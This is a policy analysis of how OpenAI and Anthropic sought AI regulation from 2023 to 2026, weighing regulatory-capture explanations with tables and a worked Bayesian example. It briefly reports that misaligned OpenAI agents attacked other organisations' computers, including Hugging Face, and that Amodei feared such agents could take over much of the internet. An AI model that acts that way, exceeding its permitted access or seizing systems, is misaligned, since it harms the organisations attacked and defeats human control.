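- **AB 1405** would require AI auditors to register and to meet standards of independence and openness.
- **SB 1119** would require safeguards for children and teenagers who use companion chatbots, including age checks, parental controls and independent audits.
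- **AB 1864** would make companies that manufacture DNA, or sell equipment for making it, follow federal screening standards.

He acknowledged that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of these bills and had reconsidered because models had become more capable. As he described them, none of the bills would let California forbid the release of a frontier model. SB 813 comes closest to licensing, but the state would approve the assessors rather than the models. AB 1864 would put most of its burden on DNA companies, so OpenAI gave up little by supporting it, although the bill would address one of the gravest risks of AI.

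Three days later, on Saturday 12 September, the leaders of OpenAI's main competitors joined in. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, gives the order of events. Amodei published an essay at 10 a.m. calling for slower progress. An hour later Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now included the AI developer formerly called xAI, wrote, "Dario is right." Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m. that "we need to pace the frontier". That day *Fortune* also released an interview in which he said OpenAI would not go public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said at 7 p.m. that the essay's direction was right but its details needed work.

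*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face had shown how a group of misaligned agents could behave. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group could take over much of the internet. He thought the 2023 call for a pause had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about how AI goes wrong. He wrote that an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk.

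He proposed three steps. First, each frontier lab would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as an employee, so that they could check whether the lab was following its own safety practices. Anthropic immediately committed to this and called on governments to require it of the other labs. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Some of this cooperation would need government support because it raised legal difficulties, as Anthropic had noted in 2023 when it asked for guidance on antitrust law. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, above all China.

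On 21 September OpenAI made its own international proposal, *Building standards for the next phase of AI*. The company called for national and international standards to fit together and for common methods of measuring models and reporting incidents, and it wanted the United States to lead. Ruberry (2026) noted in *OpenAI calls for global US-led coalition on AI safety* that Washington was also discussing a possible AI hotline with China. A coalition that measures models in the same way could spot danger earlier, but measuring is a much smaller task than the inspecting and restricting that OpenAI's leaders in 2023 wanted an international agency to do.

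Altman and Amodei spoke to the UN Security Council on 23 September. Altman said that no level of catastrophic risk from AI was acceptable and called for global standards, according to Stanciuc's *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reported that both men warned of people losing control of AI systems and of the systems falling into the wrong hands. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face was also due to brief the council, according to The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Hugging Face execs to brief UNSC on AI dangers, capabilities*. In 2023 he had wanted power over AI to be spread more widely, and his company had since been the victim of the summer's worst incident.

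Swartz (2026), in *AI CEOs Warn UN Security Council of Humanity-Level Risks, Urge Global Standards*, described the message as a call for governments to intervene because companies could not regulate themselves. The message put Altman and Amodei at odds with President Trump, who opposed such regulation. Trump also did not want an international body with real powers, which would have needed his consent. In 2023, by contrast, many American politicians had welcomed Altman's ideas, and the UN secretary-general had supported an agency.

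### The White House accord

Six days later, on 29 September, several of the same companies were at the White House. Trump and six AI firms signed a voluntary accord, with the companies promising internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Brockman represented OpenAI. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* listed Amodei, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Sundar Pichai of Google and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia among the others at the meeting.

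The promises included independent audits and protection against AI systems accessing computers they were not meant to enter. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety and supported a rapid expansion of data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The companies had made similar commitments to President Biden in 2023, but the new accord gave outside auditors and company boards a larger role.

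Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord gave OpenAI and Anthropic much less than they had requested that month. It made no rule mandatory, and its support for faster construction was hard to reconcile with their calls to slow down. Signing it does not prove they had abandoned those calls, since a company can accept a weak agreement while asking for a stronger law. The White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

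### The statements of 30 November

Democrats won control of Congress in November, and on the last day of the month Altman and Amodei each published a new proposal.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Altman wrote with Brockman, argued for continuing to build smarter AI while limiting how capable superintelligence becomes compared with people. Downes (2026), under the same title, quoted its two principles, that these limits should evolve and that progress past each capability threshold "should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place".

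This revived two parts of OpenAI's May 2023 proposal, the limit on the growth of capability and the threshold beyond which stricter rules begin. In 2023 OpenAI's leaders had not suggested a unit for measuring capability. Now the company proposed to use perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. To calculate it, a developer takes the probabilities the model gave to the words that actually came next, finds their geometric mean, and divides one by the result:

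perplexity = 1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Suppose Larkfield's model gave the correct word a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/8 in another. The geometric mean is 1/4, so the perplexity is 4, the same as if four words had been equally likely each time. A better model that gave the correct word a probability of 1/2 both times would have a perplexity of 2.

Larkfield can measure perplexity during training, so a regulator would not have to wait for the finished model. That would ease a problem with the capability threshold Altman preferred in 2023. But the score depends on the test text, so companies would have to agree on a text and keep it out of their training data. Perplexity also does not show what a model can do with its knowledge. Later training or better software tools can make a model much more useful to a hacker without improving its prediction of ordinary text. OpenAI's proposal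 to add other tests is therefore essential.

*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an analysis by ai-today.org, reported that the first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. The threshold and how to pass the check were still undecided. Downes thought the statement was "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is harsh, because a rule that stops a developer at a threshold would be a limit. But someone would have to choose the threshold and judge the safeguards, and if the labs did both, they would be setting the limit by agreement among themselves.

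Amodei's proposal was more specific about the state's role. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined five principles for legislation, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, described in detail:

1. A developer must assess the risks whenever it begins training a new frontier model or starts using one internally, and must disclose serious incidents.
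2. Government agencies, or private organisations they license, must test frontier models. The government can block a release, and can also block training or internal use.
3. Every frontier lab must give outside evaluators roughly the access of an employee.
4. A "speed limit" must prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human involvement. For example, a lab might have to wait before using a much more capable model to help build the next one.
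5. The law should moderate how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

In June, Amodei had asked for a power to block deployment. The November version would also let officials stop a model that a company never intended to sell. Anderljung and colleagues had recognized this need in 2023. This power matters more once models help build their successors, because much of the danger may then arise before release. Amodei wanted a "well-defined administrative process" for such decisions so that officials could not make them secretly or arbitrarily.

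He rejected broad preemption. In passages quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he wrote that a federal law should mostly set a minimum and that states should be free to go further in most areas. He also wrote that complying with the law should not protect a company from lawsuits if it failed to take reasonable care. These two positions would expose Anthropic to more rules and more legal risk than a single national rulebook would. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who often criticises the labs, strongly agreed with both but thought Anthropic's own safety practices were still badly inadequate.

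### The requests of 2023 and 2026 compared

| | OpenAI, 2023 | OpenAI, 2026 | Anthropic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What prompted the request | ChatGPT's success and the prospect of far more capable models | A jump in capabilities and signs that AI was speeding up AI research | The hacking abilities of new models, then the summer's incidents and faster AI research |
| Threshold | Capability, with computing power as an easier measure | Capability, measured partly by perplexity; level not set | Computing power, in the June plan |
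| Enforcer | A new federal agency, and later an international one | CAISI to lead testing, with independent auditors | A government agency, or private testers it licenses |
| Power to refuse | Yes, through a licence the agency could withdraw | Left open | Yes, over releases and, from November, training and internal use |
| Small developers | Exempt below the threshold | Rules only for a "handful" of well-resourced labs | Exempt from testing below the threshold |
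| Open models | Exempt below the threshold; unclear above it | No special rules for open models | Not addressed separately, but developers of advanced models must protect their weights |
| Preemption | Not part of the request | A single national standard, with matching state laws until Congress acts | Against broad preemption |
| International body | An agency like the IAEA, able to inspect and restrict | A US-led forum or coalition for common standards | A coalition of democracies, with an attempt to coordinate with China |

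OpenAI did not ask for licensing in Lehane's July or September posts, but its November principle comes closer. The principle would amount to licensing if a public body had to accept a developer's demonstration of safeguards before the developer could continue, and to an industry standard if the labs judged their own demonstrations or one another's.

OpenAI's response to Congress was equally open-ended. In a July post, Lehane called a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, a productive step and said many of its provisions deserved support. In a September post, he said OpenAI expected to support legislation that "materially raises the safety bar", but did not say whether this included a regulator that could refuse permission. Neither post mentioned the bill closest to OpenAI's original request, which Hawley and Blumenthal had introduced in September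 2025. Under that bill, a developer reportedly could not release an advanced model until it met federal safety criteria.

The treatment of open models also remained unsettled. Lehane wrote that safety rules should not become "open-weights policy by another name", and that most open models competed on cost and control instead of at the frontier. But he expected open models to approach the abilities of today's frontier, and a law would need rules for that case. Amodei's requirement to protect model weights would create a difficulty for a developer that wanted to publish them, and he did not explain in his June essay whether such a developer could comply.

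### The capture charge returns

David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump official, responded on the night of 12 September by daring OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". He suggested it might instead be a manoeuvre aimed at the coming election.

Sacks had proposed something that could be checked, which few critics had done in 2023. Both companies met part of his challenge. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. Anthropic began working with embedded evaluators and waiting 14 days after training a model before using it in research on more capable ones. It also delayed training its next model from November to January to improve weight security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had forced the delay.

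These steps took time in a race where time is valuable, so they are better evidence of sincerity than an essay. But they were short, and the companies chose the terms. A firm that expected regulation might also take such steps to gain more influence over the rules. Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. Senator Bernie Sanders was already pressing for a pause and a ban on the most advanced AI.

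OpenAI and Anthropic gave much the same reason for wanting a law rather than slowing down alone. Suppose Larkfield and Castlemere, the hypothetical established lab, each have a new model that would benefit from two more months of testing. If only Larkfield waits, Castlemere sells the better product for two months and may keep the customers afterwards. If both wait, neither loses customers to the other, so both could prefer a rule that makes everyone wait, although neither wants to go first. Amodei added that even if most labs behaved well, "the defection of one company" could put the public at risk.

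This is a good answer to the claim that a company sincere about slowing down would not need a law, but the law might still favour the companies already in front. Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Whether it would also protect the leading companies' position depends on how the rule works. Suppose Castlemere's best model scores 100 on some agreed scale and Larkfield's scores 80. A rule that lets each company improve by ten points a year would keep Castlemere 20 points ahead. If the rule instead stops any developer at 110 until it can demonstrate adequate safeguards, Castlemere will reach the limit first and Larkfield can catch up while Castlemere waits. OpenAI's second principle resembles the rule with a limit, while Amodei's fifth principle could produce either kind.

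Lehane replied to worries about competition by saying that the rules would bind only the "handful" of labs building the most capable systems, and not start-ups or researchers "operating nowhere near the frontier". He wanted a law that did not entrench incumbents. Altman gave the same assurance in 2023, and it would not help a start-up that tried to catch up. Defining the threshold by closeness to the frontier also conflicts with defining it by danger. If the threshold rises with the best models, then in two years a start-up could release something as capable as the models that worried Lehane in 2026 without following the rules. A threshold that stays at a fixed level of danger would cover that start-up, and the number of regulated labs would grow.

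Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted that Amodei was sincere but argued that his proposals all benefited Anthropic. The company wanted the government to require testing and auditing practices that it had already adopted, so its competitors would have to change more than it would. Karpf observed that Anthropic was then leading the AI race and preparing to go public, and had not delayed the offering because of its fears. The advantage is real, but Anthropic would also have it if it had adopted the practices because it thought them necessary.

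Karpf's more practical objection was that he doubted embedded evaluators could stay independent without government authority. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but those supervisors have that authority. Karpf had seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator with the same skills who earned a fifth of that, $80,000, would sooner or later apply for a job at the company, and one who earned a similar salary would probably depend on people with a financial stake in Anthropic. Amodei's November plan would answer part of this objection by making the evaluators a legal requirement, but it would still need to settle who pays them and whether they can later work for the labs.

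Sacks and Karpf both distrusted the companies, but Sacks wanted the labs to prove themselves by acting without the government, while Karpf thought outside monitoring would fail unless the government enforced it. Karpf also cited Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who argued that the commission could already do much more to hold AI companies responsible for harm. On that view, officials could start without waiting for Congress or letting the labs help write a new law. Existing consumer law would probably work better against harm to customers than against a dangerous model that a lab uses only internally.

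*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's November proposals had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. The new Congress looked more promising, since Democratic leaders had said AI would be a priority. But Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the administration would veto any regulation the Democrats passed, and that they were unlikely to find enough Republican votes to override the veto. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan was more hopeful, because Republicans had seen in the midterms that inaction could hurt them politically.

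## Why the companies asked: explanations tested against the record

Critics and defenders of the frontier labs have offered at least six explanations of why the labs asked for regulation. Nobody can observe a motive directly, but the explanations lead to different predictions about which rule a company would ask for, how it would respond to an actual bill, and what it would do when the political mood changed.

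### Six explanations

The simplest explanation is that the executives feared their own technology. One of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed thought some companies might really want to prioritize public health and safety. Gavin Baker, a technology investor, said Amodei was surely sincere in September 2026, but added that the proposals would be good for Amodei's business (Olson, 2026, *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*). A frightened executive should want strict rules for the most dangerous models and accept an imperfect bill that reduced the danger.

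Andreessen and Gurley argued in 2023 that the labs wanted a barrier to entry. Three years later, according to Olson, Gurley and David Sacks pointed out that a slowdown negotiated by the leading labs could preserve their lead. A company with this motive would be expected to ask for rules that are expensive to follow and that apply to its closest rivals.

Another suspicion is that companies ask for mild or distant rules to steer lawmakers away from stricter ones, including rules on liability, copyright and antitrust. The subtitle of *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), a paper by Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge cited in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), describes "AI safety" as "leveraged against regulatory oversight". Companies can steer lawmakers without deceiving them. *Law Proofing the Future* observes that policymakers who know they lack expertise seek it from dominant technology companies,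 which have their own interests.

Asking for rules may also be good publicity. One of Wei and colleagues' experts said companies wanted "to look good". Another thought a large company might support regulation for political advantage while a competitor was doing something unpopular. In *Sam Altman's Personal Feelings About AI Are a Huge Distraction*, Aronoff (2026) argued that technology executives benefit when the public discusses their opinions and character instead of regulating their companies.

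Amodei himself said in 2026 that competition prevents any one lab from slowing down alone. His plan therefore included common limits on progress for companies in democratic countries (Cheng, 2026, *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*). A company in such a race should want the same rule for every serious competitor.

Finally, a company may ask for a law because it doesn't expect to get one. Former OpenAI researchers came close to accusing Altman of this during the dispute over SB 1047. According to Windows Central, they wrote that "when actual regulation is on the table, he opposes it".

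| Explanation | Rule the company would ask for | When a bill appears | When politics change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere fear | Strict rules for the most dangerous models, including its own | Supports it if it reduces the danger | Keeps asking unless its view of the danger changes |
| Entry barrier | Costly rules that reach its closest rivals | Supports it if rivals would suffer more | Keeps asking wherever a government might agree |
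| Steering | Mild rules, or rules for future models | Opposes it and proposes something lighter or later | Asks for less if the new government offers less |
| Publicity | Broad proposals that sound responsible | Endorses it if it is popular | Follows public opinion |
| Race | The same rule for every serious competitor | Supports it if it binds competitors equally | Asks for less if foreign competitors gain ground |
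| Costless request | Ambitious rules that are unlikely to pass | Opposes it once it might pass | Asks for most when a law is least likely |

### Where the predictions coincide

All six explanations predict that Altman would ask for regulation in May 2023, so his request is not evidence for any one of them over the others. His exemption for existing models is only slightly more informative. An executive would exempt GPT-4 if he was frightened of AI but thought this model was not very dangerous, or if he wanted to steer lawmakers and GPT-4 was his product. The exemption is weak evidence against the entry-barrier explanation, because it also covered competitors trying to match GPT-4.

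OpenAI's preference for federal law over state law is also ambiguous evidence of its motives. Federal officials know more about weapons, which matters to someone who fears the technology, and a national rule binds every American competitor. But Congress was less likely than California to pass anything soon, so a company hoping to avoid regulation could have preferred federal law too.

OpenAI's turn against prior approval in 2025 is more useful evidence. It fits equally well whether the companies asked to steer regulation, to gain publicity, or because they had nothing to lose by asking. It fits sincere fear less well. Altman by then expected artificial general intelligence within four years, and someone who fears a danger normally wants more protection as it approaches. He may have concluded that the new administration would write a bad law, or that asking was pointless, but neither would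 explain why OpenAI also asked for relief from state laws. Fear of losing to China would explain that better, and the race account allows for it.

### Does opposing a law refute the capture charge?

People who reject the capture charge can argue that if OpenAI had wanted a barrier to newcomers, it would probably have supported SB 1047, since it could have paid for the required safety plans and yearly audits more easily than they could. OpenAI opposed the bill, and the next year Altman agreed with Senator Cruz that a heavy-handed approval system would be disastrous.

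*AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* found that every American frontier company opposed strong regulation to some degree, and that all except Anthropic supported overriding state laws even without an adequate federal framework to replace them. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) called the technology industry "remarkably unlikely to lobby for regulatory moats" in recent decades. This carries some weight because the paper opposes a central AI regulator, and a history of such lobbying would have supported its argument. However, it adds that large technology companies have often used existing regulation to their advantage.

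Critics answer that OpenAI's later conduct shows why it made the request. In 2023 the company gained goodwill and influence over the debate by supporting a strict law that had not yet been drafted. When California drafted one with enforceable duties, OpenAI said the matter belonged to Congress. When the White House asked for advice in 2025, the company proposed a voluntary partnership and protection from state regulation. Each time, it preferred something lighter or further off than the rule lawmakers were considering. Wei and colleagues report that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private. If capture includes weakening the law at the public's expense, a company attempting it would oppose binding rules.

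An OpenAI spokesperson rejected this account, saying the company "strongly" disagreed with the "mischaracterization of our position on SB 1047", Windows Central reported. Altman also preferred an agency to detailed statutes, which gave him a reason to favour regulation in general but dislike a particular bill.

The two sides are mostly arguing about different charges. Andreessen, Gurley and LeCun warned in 2023 that the labs wanted strict rules to keep competitors out. OpenAI's later opposition to such rules counts against their claim. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed feared that industry would get weak rules or none, and OpenAI's opposition fits that fear well. But if critics treat support for a law as proof of one kind of capture and opposition as proof of the other, nothing the company does could contradict them. They need to say beforehand which kind they think the company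 is attempting.

Defenders of the entry-barrier account can still reply that SB 1047 would have been a poor barrier. It would have exempted anyone who could train a model for less than $100 million, and it would have let California's attorney general sue OpenAI. A company might want a licence from a sympathetic federal agency and still oppose this bill.

### A worked example with invented numbers

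How much one act of opposition should change a person's mind depends on how strongly each explanation predicts it. Suppose Castlemere, the hypothetical established lab, asks Congress for licensing and a year later opposes a state bill that would impose costly safety duties on large developers. An observer considers only three explanations and initially thinks them equally likely. She then estimates how likely Castlemere would be to oppose the bill if each explanation were true.

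Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, tells her to multiply each starting probability by that estimate, then divide by the sum of the three products:

probability after = (probability before × chance of the act) / (sum of these products for all the explanations)

| | Entry barrier | Steering | Sincere fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
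| Chance of opposing the bill | 30% | 90% | 45% |
| Product | 10% | 30% | 15% |
| Probability after | 18% | 55% | 27% |

The three products add up to 55%, so the new probability of steering is 30/55, or about 55%. The probability of the entry-barrier account falls from 33% to 18%, but the probability that Castlemere was attempting either kind of capture rises from 67% to 73%. The observer can therefore agree with the defenders that Castlemere probably didn't want a barrier and with the critics that it was probably acting in its own interest.

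The result depends on her estimates. If she thinks the bill would have been useless as a barrier, she may decide that a barrier-seeking Castlemere would also have had a 90% chance of opposing it. The three probabilities are then 40%, 40% and 20%, and she can no longer use the act to distinguish a barrier from steering. Much of the real argument about SB 1047 is a disagreement about this estimate.

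She should also avoid counting the same evidence twice. If Castlemere's lobbyists send a nearly identical letter against a similar bill in another state, the second letter adds little evidence.

### Research on how companies influence AI policy

Wei and colleagues tried to learn what companies wanted by interviewing people who had watched them at work. They held 17 interviews, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes, with current and former congressional staff, academics, and members of think tanks and advocacy groups, including a few in Europe. They showed each expert a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. Two researchers then classified the answers independently.

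Besides agenda-setting and direct advocacy, the experts named these channels most often:

- **Academic capture (10 interviews).** Companies influence researchers, who in turn influence officials.
- **Information management (9).** Companies control which facts reach policymakers.
- **Status (7).** Officials defer to people they regard as important or brilliant.
- **Media capture (7).** Companies influence the press coverage that officials read.

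Only four experts considered donations an important channel at the time, more than a year before Leading the Future began spending on elections.

Only three interviews touched on the use of AI policy to affect competition, and two of those experts doubted that it explained much. One said developers' products were not yet commercially successful enough for them to be seeking regulatory protection. The other said building legal barriers "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs", since the cost of training already kept newcomers out. The first reason had weakened by 2026, when investors expected Anthropic to sell shares at a valuation of $2 trillion.

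One former congressional staffer suggested that a large company may want the law to require the safety work it already does, so that it has little more to spend while competitors must catch up. This would fit Anthropic's 2024 letter on SB 1047, and Karpf said much the same of the company's 2026 proposals.

Showing the experts a list may have prompted them to mention items on it. None of them worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time, so their statements about motives are outsiders' inferences.

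*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) uses news reports instead of interviews. It lists 27 mechanisms that can enable capture, from lobbying to "ethics washing", and identifies 249 instances of them in 100 articles. Seventy-five of the articles were Reuters reports published between October 2023 and March 2025, around the time of three international AI summits. The most common instances involved shaping public debate or getting round existing law, including antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law.

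They also recorded the arguments used to justify such conduct. The most frequent, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 articles, and complaints about red tape appeared in 15. Companies making these arguments want fewer rules, so the finding supports the steering account more than the entry-barrier account. But the researchers chose periods when governments were debating actual laws, and companies may have spoken differently in May 2023.

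Birhane and colleagues say they do not measure how much capture occurs. Their categories leave room for judgement. Two people coded each article separately, and for 35 of the 100 they chose none of the same mechanisms until they discussed their disagreements. They could also count a mechanism without any sign that it had changed a policy.

### The emails in Musk v. Altman

Private communications between executives would be a better source. Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who later started a competing company, sued OpenAI and Altman in 2024 over the organization's move away from its nonprofit origins. The case made many early emails public.

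On 25 May 2015, three months after his blog posts on regulation, Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to be developed anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" and added, "Obviously we'd comply with/aggressively support all regulation." The exchange appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

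This is an early form of the race account. Altman believed that the technology was coming regardless, so he wanted to lead its development, and he expected to welcome rules. There was no company to protect yet. However, he was writing to Musk, a potential backer who was worried about AI and that November described it as potentially "the biggest near-term existential threat". A promise to support regulation would have appealed to Musk whether or not Altman meant it.

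A month later Altman discussed the timing of a "regulation letter" in an email to Musk, published in Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*. He wanted to release the letter once the new lab was under way, with the explanation that the work had set him thinking about the constraints the world needed. He suspected that more people would support it by then. Musk replied, "Agree on all."

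Altman was clearly thinking about how the letter would look. His draft wording would have implied that the lab had prompted his call for rules, though he was planning the call before the lab existed. But a sincere campaigner also wants as many supporters as possible, so the email is about equally consistent with fear and a desire for publicity.

The emails also bear on Gurley's suspicion that the labs warned about open models because they feared the competition. In January 2016 Sutskever wrote that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, because someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware might otherwise build an unsafe system. In the meantime, he thought, sharing research would help OpenAI recruit. He made this safety argument for secrecy long before OpenAI sold a chatbot, but by March 2023 he considered competition the more pressing reason for secrecy.

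Even Altman's colleagues were unsure what he wanted. In September 2017, during a dispute over who would control OpenAI, Brockman and Sutskever asked him whether AGI was really his motivation and how it fitted with his "political goals". They told him that his stated reasons for wanting to be chief executive had changed. *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) records only Altman's reply that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure.

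OpenAI's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati, testified at the 2026 trial that Altman did not always tell the truth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Her testimony is a reason to give less weight to his public explanations, though it doesn't show that any particular one was false. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that the jury found Musk had sued too late, so the verdict did not settle whether Altman was honest. All of these emails are at least five years older than his request for licences, and a motive can change when a small nonprofit becomes one of the world's best-known companies.

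### What the companies gave up

A company that only wants attention, or that asks for a law it doesn't expect to pass, has no reason to accept burdens before the law requires them. On 16 September 2026, days after the heads of the leading labs agreed to slow down, TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* complained that nobody had named a model that the slowdown would delay.

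Altman told Politico that OpenAI had suspended the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed an internal alignment evaluation, a check on whether it behaves as its developers intend. Huxiu's *Sam Altman专访* (2026) is an edited Chinese version of the interview. Holding back a new model is expensive, so the suspension is evidence against the publicity and costless-request accounts, as are the pauses and delays that OpenAI and Anthropic announced that autumn. It isn't strong evidence, because OpenAI's agents had attacked other organisations' computers that summer, and a company in that position has commercial reasons not to release another unreliable model.

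Olson reported that talk of slowing down also caused a dip in global markets when Anthropic was about to file for what many expected to be the largest share offering in history. That makes such talk an unlikely way to advertise shares, although a warning that a product is dangerously powerful may also attract buyers.

In the Politico interview, Altman favoured limits and tests for frontier models but opposed licences for models a generation or two behind, even if some harm resulted. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"* that Altman still disagreed with Anthropic about regulation. Models slightly behind the frontier include some of the cheaper products most likely to take OpenAI's customers. A company trying to keep competitors out should want those models licensed most, so Altman's position is further evidence against the entry-barrier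 explanation. The exemption would also cover OpenAI's own older models.

Critics have a better case about Chinese competitors. Many American businesses use Chinese open models to save money and avoid depending on the frontier labs. Olson noted that if China refused to join a slowdown, the United States might restrict those models. The labs would then lose some of their cheapest competitors, even if no American start-up needed a licence.

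The race account fits 2026 better than 2024 or 2025. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024, although the bill would also have applied to its large American competitors, and a company that wanted a common rule had reason to support it. In 2025, OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership that would have bound nobody. These choices are consistent with the account only if OpenAI feared Chinese competition, which it cited both times.

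The companies may have had different motives. Anthropic opposed the ten-year freeze on state laws in 2025 and broad preemption in 2026. A company trying to escape binding rules would be expected to welcome both. The steering explanation therefore fits OpenAI's conduct in 2024 and 2025 much better than it fits Anthropic's. Even in 2024 it fits Anthropic less well, because the company asked California to weaken SB 1047 but then cautiously favoured the amended bill.

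### Capture without a licensing law

Regulatory capture requires both a motive and a harmful policy that the industry helped bring about. Wei and colleagues warn against accusing an industry of capture while lawmakers are still debating the rules.

By early December 2026 Congress had not passed a law requiring a licence to develop or release a frontier model. The 2023 framework from Blumenthal and Hawley remained an outline, and their 2025 bill had not become law. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act impose duties on developers without making them wait for permission. Andreessen and Gurley had feared a licence that would protect the leading labs. No such licence had been created, so if Altman was seeking one in 2023, he had not succeeded.

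Capture through weak rules is harder to rule out. At the federal level, the labs mostly faced voluntary commitments. The headline of Aronoff's *Trump Just Pledged to Let AI Companies Do Whatever They Want* (2026) expresses a common view of the White House accord. Anyone making this charge still has to show that a stricter law would have served the public better and that the companies prevented it.

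The companies' responsibility is hard to establish. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, as OpenAI wanted, but rejected OpenAI's main argument against it. The Senate rejected the freeze on state laws that much of the industry supported. Trump opposed binding rules even after OpenAI and Anthropic had asked for them. But companies and investors had spent years telling officials that regulation would let China take the lead, and by the time some of them changed their minds, the administration had adopted that argument.
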